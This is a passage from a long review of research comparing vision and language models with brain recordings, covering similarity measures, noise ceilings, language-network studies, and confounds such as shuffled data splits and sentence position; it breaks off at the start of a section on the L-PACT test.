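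The Procrustes distance is also provably stricter. If it is small, after suitable scaling, the decoders must agree closely on average. But the decoders can agree well on average even when the clouds have quite different shapes, if the differences between the two systems are spread over many dimensions.

Similarity scores do not show how either system produced its activity. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that similar decoding can come from small, unrepresentative groups of units, and that standard measures cannot distinguish systems that share circuits from systems whose combined output is merely similar. A mismatch can also mislead, as with the recurrent networks cited by Harvey and colleagues, which performed the same task with similar dynamics but had differently shaped representations.

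### Different measures, different winners

Soni, Khosla and colleagues put their finding in the title of a 2024 preprint, *Conclusions about neural network to brain alignment are profoundly impacted by the similarity measure*. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compares task-trained networks to two sets of brain recordings from monkeys. Which networks were closest to the brain depended on the measure, and so did whether they beat two baselines that the researchers made by altering the recordings. What counted as a good score also varied with the measure and the dataset.

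Averaging scores still involves a choice about how to combine them. Brain-Score takes a plain average over its tests, and *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) finds that other methods can change the conclusions.

To find out which similarity measures to trust, Wu and colleagues sorted 35 vision models, all trained on the same images, into families by design and training method. A good measure should rate models from the same family as more alike than models from different families. The gap between the two kinds of pair, divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for CKA, 2.96 for Procrustes and 2.09 for linear regression. RSA and CKA also distinguished visual areas better than regression did in fMRI recordings from four people looking at 1,000 photographs.

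Wu and colleagues then combined the measures. They built a network for each measure, linking the models it rated as similar, and repeatedly adjusted each network towards the others, so that links supported by several measures grew stronger. The gap between families rose to 12.42, and the gap between brain areas to 21.45, nearly five times that of the best single measure. These figures probably overstate the gain, since the procedure strengthens links between close neighbours and would tend to tighten any existing clusters. The combined measure also grouped self-supervised models, which learn without labels, regardless of their design. But it doesn't show which property a group's members share, and Wu and colleagues say that researchers still need the individual measures for that.

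### As similar as another brain

Even when researchers agree on a measure, they must decide what score is high enough. One standard is the noise ceiling, which is based on how reliable the recordings are. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose instead that a model should resemble a brain as closely as another brain of the same species does. To pass their full test, a model must also behave like the animal.

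For the internal part of the test, researchers calculate the distance between every pair of animals and the distance from the model to each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. Researchers can use any similarity measure, and each one defines its own version of the test.

Feather and colleagues find that models score about 90 per cent as high as brain-to-brain comparisons on common tests of the macaque inferior temporal cortex, with a slightly lower percentage in the mouse visual cortex. Models fall far short of the brain-to-brain level in a part of the monkey frontal cortex and in RSA comparisons with human responses to sound. They come close to it in the rodent entorhinal cortex, but the grid-cell case shows that predicting activity well there does not guarantee that a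 model has the right mechanism.

Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that none exists when the data come from few animals. The well-known macaque dataset that Feather and colleagues discuss has recordings from only two monkeys, so only one pair of brains can be compared.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, choose their similarity measure by comparing brains with each other. They look for the strictest set of mathematical transformations that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, then allow only those transformations when comparing a model with a brain. Matching neurons one to one is too strict, because the number of neurons in the human cortex can differ by a factor of two between people. A very flexible transformation could make different brain areas look alike.

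They first tried this on copies of one network trained from different random starting points. A linear mapping between copies worked only moderately well on the units' final outputs, but very well on the signals just before each unit applied its activation function, the fixed curve that converts its input to an output. The best transformation therefore undid the curve, applied a linear mapping and reapplied the curve. An approximate version also beat plain linear regression in recordings from 31 mice. In human fMRI, no other method beat ridge regression, perhaps because the scans are too coarse to show the effect.

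Ridge regression was also the best at separating brain areas in the human data. This conflicts with the result from Wu and colleagues, although both groups used the same collection of scans. Wu and colleagues used ordinary least squares instead of ridge and calculated separation differently. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so it is too early to say that regression is inherently bad at telling areas apart.

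Thobani and colleagues also say the regression must be run in both directions. Predicting the brain from the model barely distinguished ordinary vision networks from ones trained to arrange similar units near each other, as the visual cortex does. Predicting the model from the brain separated them clearly and favoured the brain-like arrangement. This reverse direction penalises features that the model has and the brain lacks, which ordinary brain scores do not. It could also penalise features that the brain has but the recording missed, a possibility Thobani and colleagues plan to investigate.

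*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI scans of ten people watching three-second videos. With linear regression, the best models equalled or exceeded the brain-to-brain score in almost every visual area, but with RSA they did not. Quite different models also effectively tied for first place.

Models succeed with regression partly because they are compared with predictions from a single other person's scan, which contains noise that a model's activations don't. Averaging the scans of the other nine people removes much of that noise and makes the benchmark substantially harder to match. Höfling and colleagues think this harder benchmark may be more meaningful.

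They also devised a test based on how brain areas relate to one another. The primary visual cortex (V1) in one person most resembles V1 in another person, followed by neighbouring areas and then distant ones. Each area has its own profile of similarities to other areas, and these profiles are very consistent from person to person. A model layer that resembles V1 should have the same profile. A layer that predicts V1 and much later areas equally well may be a useful predictor, but it is a poor model of V1 in particular.

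All 47 models matched these profiles less well than other people's brains did. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models from Meta, had the highest overall scores on both RSA and regression but low profile similarity for most areas. Requiring a good profile match as well as a good score left far fewer candidate models for most areas. Höfling and colleagues conclude that high scores may be enough to show that a model is useful for prediction, but that claims that it computes like the brain need further evidence.

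### Newman's objection

RSA, CKA and the profile test all compare structure, meaning the relations among responses rather than the responses themselves. A philosophical worry about structure dates from 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the physical world. If we claim only that some relations among a group of things form a certain structure, the claim is true of any group with enough members, because we can always define relations that fit.

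We can label four coins so that coins 1 and 2 are "alike", coins 3 and 4 are "alike", and every other pair is "different". The coins then have exactly the structure of the shape system in the table above. If labeling things this way is enough to make them share a structure with a brain, then sharing one means almost nothing.

The reply to Newman's objection is that researchers fix the comparison in advance. They know which responses correspond because both systems receive the same stimuli, and they choose beforehand which relation to compare, such as one minus the correlation between patterns of activity. Whether the two matrices then agree is an empirical question, and they can disagree, as they did for the second set of objects. The reply is weaker when researchers try many layers, brain areas and distance measures and report the best match, because that restores some of the freedom to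 choose relations that Newman objected to.

Choosing a similarity measure doesn't show that it is the right one. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different similarity measures within RSA pick out different mechanisms in the network and the brain, and that RSA can't determine which of these mechanisms matters for recognising objects.

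Some philosophers would say this asks too much. On a holistic view, a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations in the same system, so two systems with matching relations have similar representations by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that this view leaves out what most neuroscientists want to know, such as whether the visual system identifies objects by shape or surface. The modulation effect is also a problem for holism, which would imply that the shape and texture systems have the same representations of the first four objects but different representations of the second four.

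## What studies of the brain's language areas found

Most of the evidence about language comes from fitted regressions, so the cautions about flexible readouts apply throughout. Much of the later work builds on Schrimpf and colleagues' comparison of 43 language models.

### Forty-three models and three datasets

Schrimpf's team used models that other people had designed. The simplest, such as GloVe, give each word one fixed list of numbers. Recurrent networks read a text word by word and carry a running summary forward. The rest were transformers, including GPT-2 and BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words from the text on both sides. The team tested all 43 on three sets of recordings from the language network:

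| Dataset | People | Recording | Material | Ceiling | GPT-2 XL's share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | 10 | fMRI | Short passages, read a sentence at a time | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Fedorenko2016 | 5 | ECoG | 52 unconnected sentences, read a word at a time | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| Blank2014 | 5 | fMRI | Five-minute stories, heard | 0.20 | 32% |

GPT-2 XL did worst on the stories, which are the closest of the three to everyday listening. Schrimpf and colleagues suggest that following a story may require long stretches of context, while the models mostly captured local coherence.

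They drew three main conclusions:

1. The best transformers predict nearly all the explainable variance in responses to sentences, and models that do well on one dataset tend to do well on others.
2. Models that are better at predicting the next word also predict brain activity and reading times better. Skill at other language tasks makes no such difference.
3. A model's architecture contributes substantially to its match with the brain.

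Together, they took these results as evidence that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain".

The second conclusion rests on a correlation of 0.44 between next-word accuracy and brain score, averaged over the datasets. Accuracy therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in brain score between models, and the correlation was not significant for the ECoG data. The 43 models also differed in size, design and training text, any of which could affect both accuracy and brain score. Schrimpf and colleagues say that retraining many models from scratch to separate these factors would have cost too much.

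The reading times came from 179 people who revealed a story one word at a time by pressing a button. Models with higher brain scores predicted these times better, with a correlation of 0.65. However, in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) found that various untrained networks also predict them well above chance. They concluded that a model's fit to reading times probably has little to do with how it represents the text, and moved their reading-time results to a supplement.

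For the third conclusion, Schrimpf and colleagues ran the models with random weights, before any training. Untrained GPT-2 XL averaged about 51 per cent of the ceiling. When each word was instead given a list of random numbers as long as GPT-2 XL's, the score was below 15 per cent, so having many features was not enough to reach 51 per cent. Schrimpf's team speculated that a transformer blends each word with its neighbours in a somewhat brain-like way even before training. However, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* has since attributed over 98 per cent of what untrained GPT-2 XL explained to word position and word rate.

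### Networks trained for the comparison

Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, trained their own networks, which gave them more control over how the networks differed. The 36 small transformers had 4 to 12 layers and learned from the same Wikipedia text, some by predicting the next word and others by filling in missing words. They also tested the networks at 100 stages of training, so they could compare the same network when it was bad at predicting words and when it was good. The brain data came from 102 people who read isolated Dutch sentences during an hour of fMRI and an hour of MEG.

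As the networks got better at predicting words, their activations predicted brain activity better. The correlation was 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG, and it was higher in the middle layers, which also had the best brain scores. Word-prediction accuracy mattered more to these scores than the amount of training, the choice of layer or any feature of the architecture. These results are better evidence for Schrimpf's second conclusion than a comparison of ready-made models, although *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery* disputes that prediction is the reason language models fit brain data.

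The trend also did not hold for the most accurate next-word networks. The networks matched fMRI best when they guessed 32 per cent of words correctly and MEG best at 43 per cent, but those that reached 46 per cent had lower brain scores. This decline may occur only in small networks, since *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that larger models predict ECoG recordings better, and some of the models it compares had the same training text.

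The raw scores were tiny. A middle layer's activations predicted fMRI with an average correlation of 0.048 and MEG with 0.041, which is about a quarter of one per cent of the variance or less. These are averages over the whole brain, and the researchers did not average repeated readings to reduce the noise. Predictions from other people's brain activity, the supposed ceiling, scored only slightly higher for fMRI, at 0.060, and lower for MEG, at 0.020. The model's MEG score was therefore twice the ceiling, which illustrates Maier and colleagues' point that ceilings based on other brains tend to be too low. With about a hundred participants, even the model's small correlations were far beyond chance, but untrained networks also scored 0.019 for fMRI and 0.018 for MEG.

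Caucheteux and King used the MEG recordings to see when different kinds of information appeared in the brain. A network trained only to recognise written characters matched the primary visual cortex best about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared. Word-level information added most at around 400 milliseconds, in the left temporal and frontal lobes. Context added most at about a second, in many areas on both sides of the brain. They concluded that language models "partially converge towards brain-like solutions". They found that better word predictors carry more information that a regression can relate to brain activity, which could be true even if the models and the brain use quite different solutions.

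The match also varies with how well people follow a story. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2022), in *Deep language algorithms predict semantic comprehension from brain activity*, analysed fMRI scans of 101 people who listened to 70 minutes of short stories. The better listeners understood a story, the better GPT-2's activations predicted their brain activity, with a correlation of 0.50. This suggests that the match depends on more than the sound of the words. The correlation could partly reflect attention, though, because someone whose mind wanders will understand less of the story and also have less brain activity that follows it.

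### A child's worth of text

Hosseini and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The model trained on 100 million words already came close to the best score on Pereira2018. They cite estimates that a child hears between 9 and 110 million words by the age of ten. The result bears on a common objection that language models learn from far more text than any person could read, since many train on billions of words.

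That model had gone through its text many times, processing nearly 1.9 billion tokens, which is not much like how a child learns language. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers tested a GPT-2 model that someone else had trained on more than 9 billion tokens, at several points during its training. In the early stages, no passage had yet been repeated. After about 105 million tokens, this model too had nearly reached its best match with the brain. In both experiments, models that predicted words better also matched the brain better, and none of the test sentences had appeared in the training text.

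Hosseini and colleagues judged whether a model was close to the best by comparing its scores with those of a fully trained GPT-2. Pereira2018 has only ten participants, so a modest difference would be hard to detect. The researchers conclude that a realistic amount of text may be enough to train a model that predicts brain responses to sentences. This weakens the objection about quantity, but it doesn't show that the model learns as children do, since children hear conversation rather than encyclopaedia articles and can see what people are talking about.

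### Brain activity before a word begins

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, tested whether listeners predict upcoming words without being told to. They used the podcast recordings that Zada and colleagues later released.

The researchers first measured how predictable the story was. They split 300 people recruited online into six groups and had each group guess every next word in one part of the transcript. On average, 28 per cent of guesses were right, compared with 6 per cent for always guessing "the". Words that were easier for people to predict also tended to be easier for GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.79, and GPT-2's top guess matched the most common human guess for about half the words.

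For the brain recordings, Goldstein and colleagues began with GloVe, which gives each word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. GPT-2's activations carry information about earlier words, which the listener has already heard, so they could match the signal before a word begins even if the brain predicted nothing. At 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere, GloVe's numbers predicted activity best 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but they did better than chance from as early as 800 milliseconds before it.

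At the story's average pace, 800 milliseconds is about two words. Neighbouring words tend to go together, so a response to "happy" might look like a prediction of "birthday". The researchers tried several ways to exclude this:

- They replaced GloVe's numbers with random ones, which contain nothing about which words go together.
- They removed pairs of words that occurred more than once in the story.
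- They checked whether adding the upcoming word to the previous word improved the prediction of brain activity, and it did.

The early signal remained in all three tests. The study also looked at words that GPT-2 had failed to predict. Before such a word began, the brain signal fitted the word GPT-2 had predicted, and afterwards it fitted the word the speaker said.

Goldstein and colleagues found that the brain signal before a word is heard contains information related to that word. They concluded that the brain constantly predicts the next word. Researchers still dispute whether that information is a prediction or comes from the words already heard, partly because GPT-2's predictions also depend on those words.

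They proposed two further principles that brains and models share. The first is surprise at unlikely words. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, brain activity was higher for words to which GPT-2 had assigned a low probability. The second is that the representation of a word depends on its context. GPT-2's activations significantly predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 where GloVe did not. To remove the context while keeping the same model, the researchers averaged GPT-2's activations over every occurrence of a word, so that "monkey" had the same numbers throughout the story. The advantage over GloVe then disappeared.

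Goldstein and colleagues wrote that the brain probably implements these principles differently from transformers, which process many words in parallel, while the brain mostly handles them one after another. They also denied that such models think or understand, and said that the models "simply echo the statistics of their input".

### The order of layers and the timing of responses

In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) returned to the same podcast story. This time they used all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL and found when each layer best predicted the brain signal. Their main analysis covered the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly.

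In the inferior frontal gyrus, a region that includes Broca's area, early layers predicted activity best near the start of a word and deeper layers did so later. The correlation between a layer's depth and the time when it predicted best was 0.85. It was 0.92 in the front part of the superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 at the tip of the temporal lobe, where there were only six electrodes. The middle part of the superior temporal gyrus, near the early auditory cortex, showed no clear pattern. The results were similar with Llama 2, a later model from Meta. Symbolic descriptions of the story's speech sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning did not capture the timing as well.

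These high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers calculated each one across 48 layers, using signals averaged over electrodes, and neighbouring layers have similar activations, so they aren't 48 independent observations. Stronger evidence comes from Raugel and colleagues, who found the same order with MEG, in different listeners and with many more models.

Goldstein and colleagues conclude that a language model's layers can be used to model how comprehension unfolds over time. The sequence appeared within single brain regions, and two neighbouring parts of the inferior frontal gyrus did not differ in timing, so the layers did not correspond to a chain of separate brain areas there. One region may rework its own activity over a few hundred milliseconds, whereas a transformer passes its activations through a series of different layers.

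### Mandarin, English and French

Most of these studies used English, and those that recorded from electrodes had few participants. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed fMRI scans of 49 English speakers, 35 Mandarin speakers and 28 French speakers. Each person had listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for a little over an hour and a half. The researchers used a multilingual version of BERT to predict activity in 416 regions covering the whole brain. They tested each regression on a complete section of about ten minutes that they had left out when fitting it, which is a stricter test than holding out scattered words.

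The model predicted activity better than chance in all three languages, and in many of the same brain regions. These included temporal and frontal language areas, regions involved in memory and following a narrative, and some structures below the cortex. Models trained on a single language gave similar maps. The match is therefore not specific to English or to one group of listeners, but it was weak. When Yang and colleagues averaged scores within large brain networks, the highest average was 0.038. Because this is a raw correlation, it can't be compared with Schrimpf's percentages, but it is similar to what Caucheteux and King found.

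Yang and colleagues found no sign that deeper layers corresponded to later stages of the brain's processing. The best layer for a region in one language barely predicted the best layer for that region in another, and most pairs of layers gave similar scores in most regions. GPT-2 and Mistral, a newer and larger model, showed no simple progression either. These results are compatible with the 2025 podcast study because Yang and colleagues looked for an order across brain areas, while Goldstein's team found an order in time. Yang and colleagues used one image every two seconds, which is too slow to reveal that order.

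Fixed word lists predicted brain activity at least as well as the multilingual BERT did. The apparent conflict with the podcast result may arise because BERT had less context to use. Yang and colleagues gave it only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, whereas GPT-2 had received up to 1,024 tokens of the podcast. BERT's last layer did add information in 46 of the 416 regions compared with its own input layer, which ignores context.

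### From a match to a shared code

*Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026), a perspective in the journal *Neuron*, offers an ambitious interpretation of this evidence. Nastase, Zada and Uri Hasson, who worked on both podcast studies, wrote it with the linguist Adele Goldberg. They argue that language models succeed because they learn from words in context and represent grammar, meaning and everything else about language as patterns across the same large set of units. They think the brain uses a similar solution, and that linguists' separate systems of rules for grammar and meaning are the wrong basis for explaining how the brain processes language.

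In their view, a good regression fit means that the model captures features of the text that brain activity also encodes, but does not by itself show a similar architecture or algorithm between the model and the brain. They defend the narrower claim that brains and models use the same format, in which many units jointly represent each word and each unit helps represent many things.

Even the claim that brains and models share a format needs more support than a good brain score. An encoding model by design adds up the activity of many units in a language model, so it could predict activity in a brain that stored grammar as explicit rules, as long as the language model carried the same information in some form. Nastase and colleagues similarly note that a researcher can recover parts of speech from a language model's activations even if the model never uses those categories. Their case for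 a shared format is stronger where they draw on other evidence, such as recordings in which single neurons in language areas respond to mixtures of linguistic features.

Some studies also try to examine a model's computation more directly. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* isolates what each of BERT's attention heads adds to the representation of a word. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from other words. Their contributions predicted brain activity about as well as BERT's full activations did, and generally better than standard grammatical labels. Although these contributions are intermediate steps in BERT's calculation, the study still tests whether a regression can relate them to brain activity.

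Nastase and colleagues list many differences between models and brains. Transformers can look back at thousands of earlier tokens exactly as they were, while a listener has to condense speech as it arrives. Most models learn from text alone, without a body or anyone to talk to, and their units are much simpler than real neurons. Yet they conclude that the success of language models is "rooted in the same computational principles that govern biological brains", which is a much stronger claim than the one about format.

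Yang and colleagues explain the match with fewer assumptions. Language has statistical and semantic structure, and any system that processes it well will probably pick up some of that structure. Activity in a brain or a model could then be used to predict activity in the other, even if the two don't represent language in the same way or process it in the same steps.

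## Timing, position and other confounds in brain scores

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge*, reanalyzed the three datasets that Schrimpf's team had used, testing 45 language models, 36 of them from the original comparison. The original study's main conclusions about trained models did not hold up, in large part because of how it had chosen its test data. Papers often leave out this detail.

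### How shuffled splits leak information

In Pereira2018, people read short passages one sentence at a time. With a contiguous split, researchers hold out whole passages for testing. With a shuffled split, they hold out scattered sentences, so the test data might include the second sentence of a passage while the first and third are in the training data.

This makes the test too easy, because brain activity at one moment resembles activity shortly before and after, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Blood flow rises and falls slowly, and a person's alertness varies over time. The preprocessing of Pereira2018 removed drifts slower than 200 seconds, but a four-sentence passage takes only about half a minute, so faster changes could remain. Suppose someone is unusually alert during one passage, and a voxel reads 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9 above its average for the four sentences. We can guess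 from the other three values that the second is about 1.0, without using the text.

A regression on a language model's activations can make the same prediction. GPT-2 XL receives the earlier sentences of a passage along with the current one, so its activations for sentences in the same passage tend to be similar. The regression can use that similarity to identify a sentence's passage, then predict that the voxel responded as it did during the rest of that passage.

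To find out how much this is worth, Hadidi and colleagues built a timing baseline, which they call OASM, that contains nothing about the words. It gives each sentence a list of numbers, with one entry for every sentence in the dataset. For sentence $i$, entry $j$ is roughly proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

if the two sentences belong to the same passage, and 0 if they don't. Neighbouring sentences therefore get similar lists, and sentences from different passages get lists with nothing in common. All a regression can do with these is predict that a held-out sentence will produce much the same response as its neighbours. With contiguous splits the baseline scores zero, since the training data contain no neighbours. The researchers tried 48 values of $\sigma$ and kept the best, to match the choice among GPT-2 XL's 48 layers.

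With shuffled splits, the timing baseline equalled or beat GPT-2 XL on all three datasets. This held whether the researchers used GPT-2 XL's activations at the last token, averaged them over tokens or summed them. Ridge regression narrowed the gap on Pereira2018, but GPT-2 XL never did significantly better than the baseline. An earlier preprint by the same team, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), found that the baseline explained about 100 times as much variance as GPT-2 XL on Blank2014, the story dataset.

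Two predictors can score equally well and still explain different things, so Hadidi and colleagues also measured the overlap. They fitted a regression with both sets of features and calculated

$$1-\frac{R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{baseline}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT-2 XL}}}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variance explained in held-out data. If the baseline explains 6 per cent, GPT-2 XL 5 per cent and the two together 7 per cent, then GPT-2 XL adds only one of its five points, and the baseline accounts for 80 per cent of what it explained. The real figures were over 80 per cent for Pereira2018, over 50 per cent for the ECoG dataset, Fedorenko2016, and nearly 100 per cent for Blank2014. The ECoG figure is probably lower because electrical activity changes faster than blood flow.

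Some of this overlap may be a response to language. Sentences in one passage share a topic, so a voxel that responds to it would also give similar readings throughout the passage. Nobody can separate the two explanations in these datasets. But if a baseline without any words can match a high score, that score is no evidence about how the brain processes language.

### What changed with contiguous splits

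Hadidi and colleagues then ran the models with contiguous splits. Kauf and colleagues had noted in favour of shuffling that it lets the training data cover more topics. But Pereira2018 has three or four passages on each topic, so Hadidi's team could hold out one passage and still train on the others on that topic.

Without shuffling, GPT-2 XL's scores fell but stayed significantly above the timing baseline's score of zero, so the model predicts something beyond timing. On Pereira2018, its early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, but its middle layers scored best without shuffling. Across the 48 layers, the shuffled and unshuffled scores correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens. On Blank2014, the pattern also reversed for two of the three ways of combining tokens, while on Fedorenko2016 it stayed similar. Shuffling can therefore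 change which layers score best, so a study that picks the best layer and examines what it represents could pick the wrong one.

Schrimpf's team had also found that GPT-style models, which use only the text before a word, matched the brain better than BERT-style models, which use the text on both sides. But with contiguous splits and the best way of combining tokens for each model, GPT-style models had no consistent advantage over BERT-style models or modern recurrent networks.

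Using only the last token contributed to the original result. On Pereira2018, even with contiguous splits, 51 per cent of the pairings between a GPT-style and a BERT-style model significantly favoured the GPT-style one when the researchers used the last token, but fewer than 10 per cent did when they averaged or summed across tokens. Only the last token in a GPT-style model can draw on the whole sentence, whereas every token in a BERT-style model can, so the BERT-style model's last token, the full stop, is probably not an especially good summary of the sentence.

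The most influential of the original claims was that better next-word predictors have higher brain scores. Hadidi and colleagues used the prediction scores from Schrimpf's study and found that the correlation now depended on two models, GloVe and word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and do badly at both prediction and matching the brain. Among the other 34 models, the correlation was not significant on any dataset. Testing GPT-style and BERT-style models separately produced only one significant correlation. The claim that models rank similarly on different datasets also depended on GloVe and word2vec.

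With 34 models and recordings from five or ten people, a modest correlation could easily go undetected. Still, a later study, *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the relationship may be real only for models that predict poorly. It followed eight models through training on about 300 billion tokens. Prediction and brain score improved together for roughly the first 2 billion tokens, and then the correlation faded. Hadidi and colleagues compared only models that had finished training.

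AlKhamissi and colleagues also used a stricter split for Pereira2018 that held out whole topics, citing the 2024 preprint. This halved the raw scores of trained models. To check their measures, they gave models random tokens instead of the real text, which should sharply lower any measure of brain match. The regression score dropped sharply, but CKA stayed about the same, so they stopped using CKA for these datasets.

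### Position, word rate and word meaning

Contiguous splits stop a regression from copying a sentence's neighbours, but they don't remove patterns that recur in every passage. If a voxel always responds more to the first sentence of a passage than to the fourth, the regression can learn this from the training passages and apply it to new ones. Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a second baseline from position and word rate (the number of words in each sample), and added GloVe where it helped.

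| Dataset | Simple features | Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance they account for | Where adding GPT-2 XL still helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | Sentence's place in the passage, number of words, GloVe | Over 85% | About 3.4% of voxels |
| Fedorenko2016 | Word's place in the sentence | Over 80% | About 4.7% of electrodes |
| Blank2014 | Time since the story began, words per two seconds | Nearly 100% | None of 60 brain regions |

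The results were similar for three other models, including one from Meta's more recent Llama 3.2 family. In the 2024 preprint, Feghhi and colleagues had analysed Pereira2018 by adding the features in steps. Sentence position and length accounted for 39 per cent of the variance in brain responses that GPT-2 XL explained in the larger of the dataset's two experiments, and 61 per cent in the smaller. Adding GloVe raised these figures to 85 and 90 per cent.

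Not all of this is an artefact, because GloVe carries information about what words mean, and a brain response to word meaning is a response to language. Position is harder to interpret. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word through a sentence. The researchers who collected the data thought this reflected the sentence's meaning being built up, but a feature that counts words would predict the rise very well. In Blank2014, the position effect occurs at the start of each story. Antonello and colleagues had found a similar signal in the first 100 seconds of other stories and excluded that period from their tests.

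The result undermines the inference that GPT-2 XL's high score comes from its use of context. GPT-2 XL differs from GloVe mainly in using context, and on these datasets features that ignore context do nearly as well.

Two technical problems could make the simple features look better than they are. First, the regression has to fit 1,600 weights for GPT-2 XL from a few hundred noisy samples, but only a handful for position and word rate. Ridge regression reduces this handicap but doesn't remove it. Second, the share in the table is a ratio, which becomes unstable when GPT-2 XL explains almost nothing. This is the case for Blank2014, where the share is nearly 100 per cent but the preprint found no region that GPT-2 XL predicted significantly better than a constant would.

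### Why untrained networks score well

Schrimpf's team took the scores of untrained GPT-2 XL as a possible sign that the transformer architecture is somewhat brain-like. Hadidi and colleagues instead attribute over 98 per cent of the untrained network's score on each of the three datasets to position and word rate. Adding the untrained network to those two features did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel, electrode or region.

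Feghhi and colleagues explain how random weights can carry this information. GPT-2 adds a list of numbers to each token according to its place in the text. In an untrained network these lists are random, but every text gets the same ones, so sentences in the same position end up with similar activations. Information about length comes from the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Its outputs average slightly more than zero even when its inputs average zero, so summing the activations over a longer sentence gives a larger total.

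AlKhamissi and colleagues found that untrained models still scored about half as well as trained ones when they held out whole topics. When they tested the parts of a single untrained transformer layer, attention combined with position information scored highest. Even a plain average over the tokens did better than the last token alone. They conclude that the match comes from combining information across the context. Their result is also compatible with the simpler explanation that the scores reflect where the sentence falls, since an average over tokens that carry position information would reflect that too.

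*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) reports that, on 243 sentences from Pereira2018, removing position information from trained models lowered their brain scores by up to 0.4. Parra takes this as a sign that sentence structure matters, but the scores would also fall if the regression had been relying on position itself.

Three transformers trained on protein sequences scored 0.03 or less, against 0.23 for the weakest model trained on text. The protein models also have position information, so they should have done better if that were enough for a good score. Their low scores may be due to Parra taking their activations from a special token placed before the sentence instead of adding up all the tokens, which would make length harder to recover. Parra does not report whether the test data consisted of whole passages.

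### How far the problem reaches

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets. They found eight studies that used shuffled splits, and only Kauf and colleagues clearly reported this. But of 28 language studies that used other recordings, only one used shuffled splits. The podcast studies and Caucheteux and King's comparison of small transformers, for example, used contiguous splits.

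This problem affects the study by Hosseini and colleagues, which found that a model trained on about as much language as a child encounters nearly matched the best score on Pereira2018. With shuffled splits, a baseline trained on no text at all does about as well as a fully trained GPT-2 XL, so reaching that score is weak evidence about how much text a brain-like model needs. The result might hold with a contiguous split, but someone would have to rerun the analysis to find out.

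In June 2025, Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the podcast studies, published a review of the preprint, *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*. He called the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct" but worried that readers would take it as a verdict on the whole field. He pointed to larger datasets in which better next-word predictors do have higher brain scores. Caucheteux and King's has about a hundred people, and another has only a few, each of whom listened to five hours of stories. Hadidi and colleagues agree that evidence from other datasets is somewhat mixed but leans towards a correlation.

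Nastase also thinks the three datasets are odd. In two of them, people read isolated sentences or short passages, which give a language model little context. Stopping and starting between items may also produce large swings in the signal that are unrelated to the text's content.

His other objection concerns the choice of voxels. The localizer picks voxels that respond strongly to sentences in general, but an encoding model needs voxels whose response varies from one sentence to the next. A position baseline might do unusually well on voxels that are always highly active during reading. Hadidi and colleagues list this among their limitations. The published version of their paper differs from the preprint on some technical points that Nastase had questioned. The wording of the title also changed, from illusions of alignment that "emerge" to spurious alignment that "can emerge".

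An independent test on longer recordings supports both the criticism and Nastase's caution. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) compared ways of splitting fMRI data from 18 people who heard a 56-minute story and 49 who heard *The Little Prince*. Contiguous splits gave substantially lower scores than shuffled ones, and also discarding samples at the boundary between training and test data lowered scores a little further.

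With stricter splits in place of shuffled ones, small language models still predicted activity in the language network better than word rate or fixed word lists did. The same was true of a third dataset, in which eight people each listened to about six hours of stories and the models were tested on a separate story. But Binhuraib and colleagues compared the language models with each simple feature separately. We don't know how much of the lead would remain against a baseline that combined word rate, position and word lists, like the one Hadidi and colleagues used.

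They also found that people who moved their heads more in the scanner had lower brain scores. A difference in score between two groups could therefore reflect how much each group moved.

Researchers have begun to change their methods. For example, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses the original three datasets but keeps samples from the same context together when splitting the data. It also compares trained models with versions of the same architecture that have random weights.

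### The L-PACT test

Jia's finding that none of 414 predictions passed every control comes from a procedure called L-PACT, which Jia, the sole author, described in a preprint in May 2026. The models had to meet several requirements at once:

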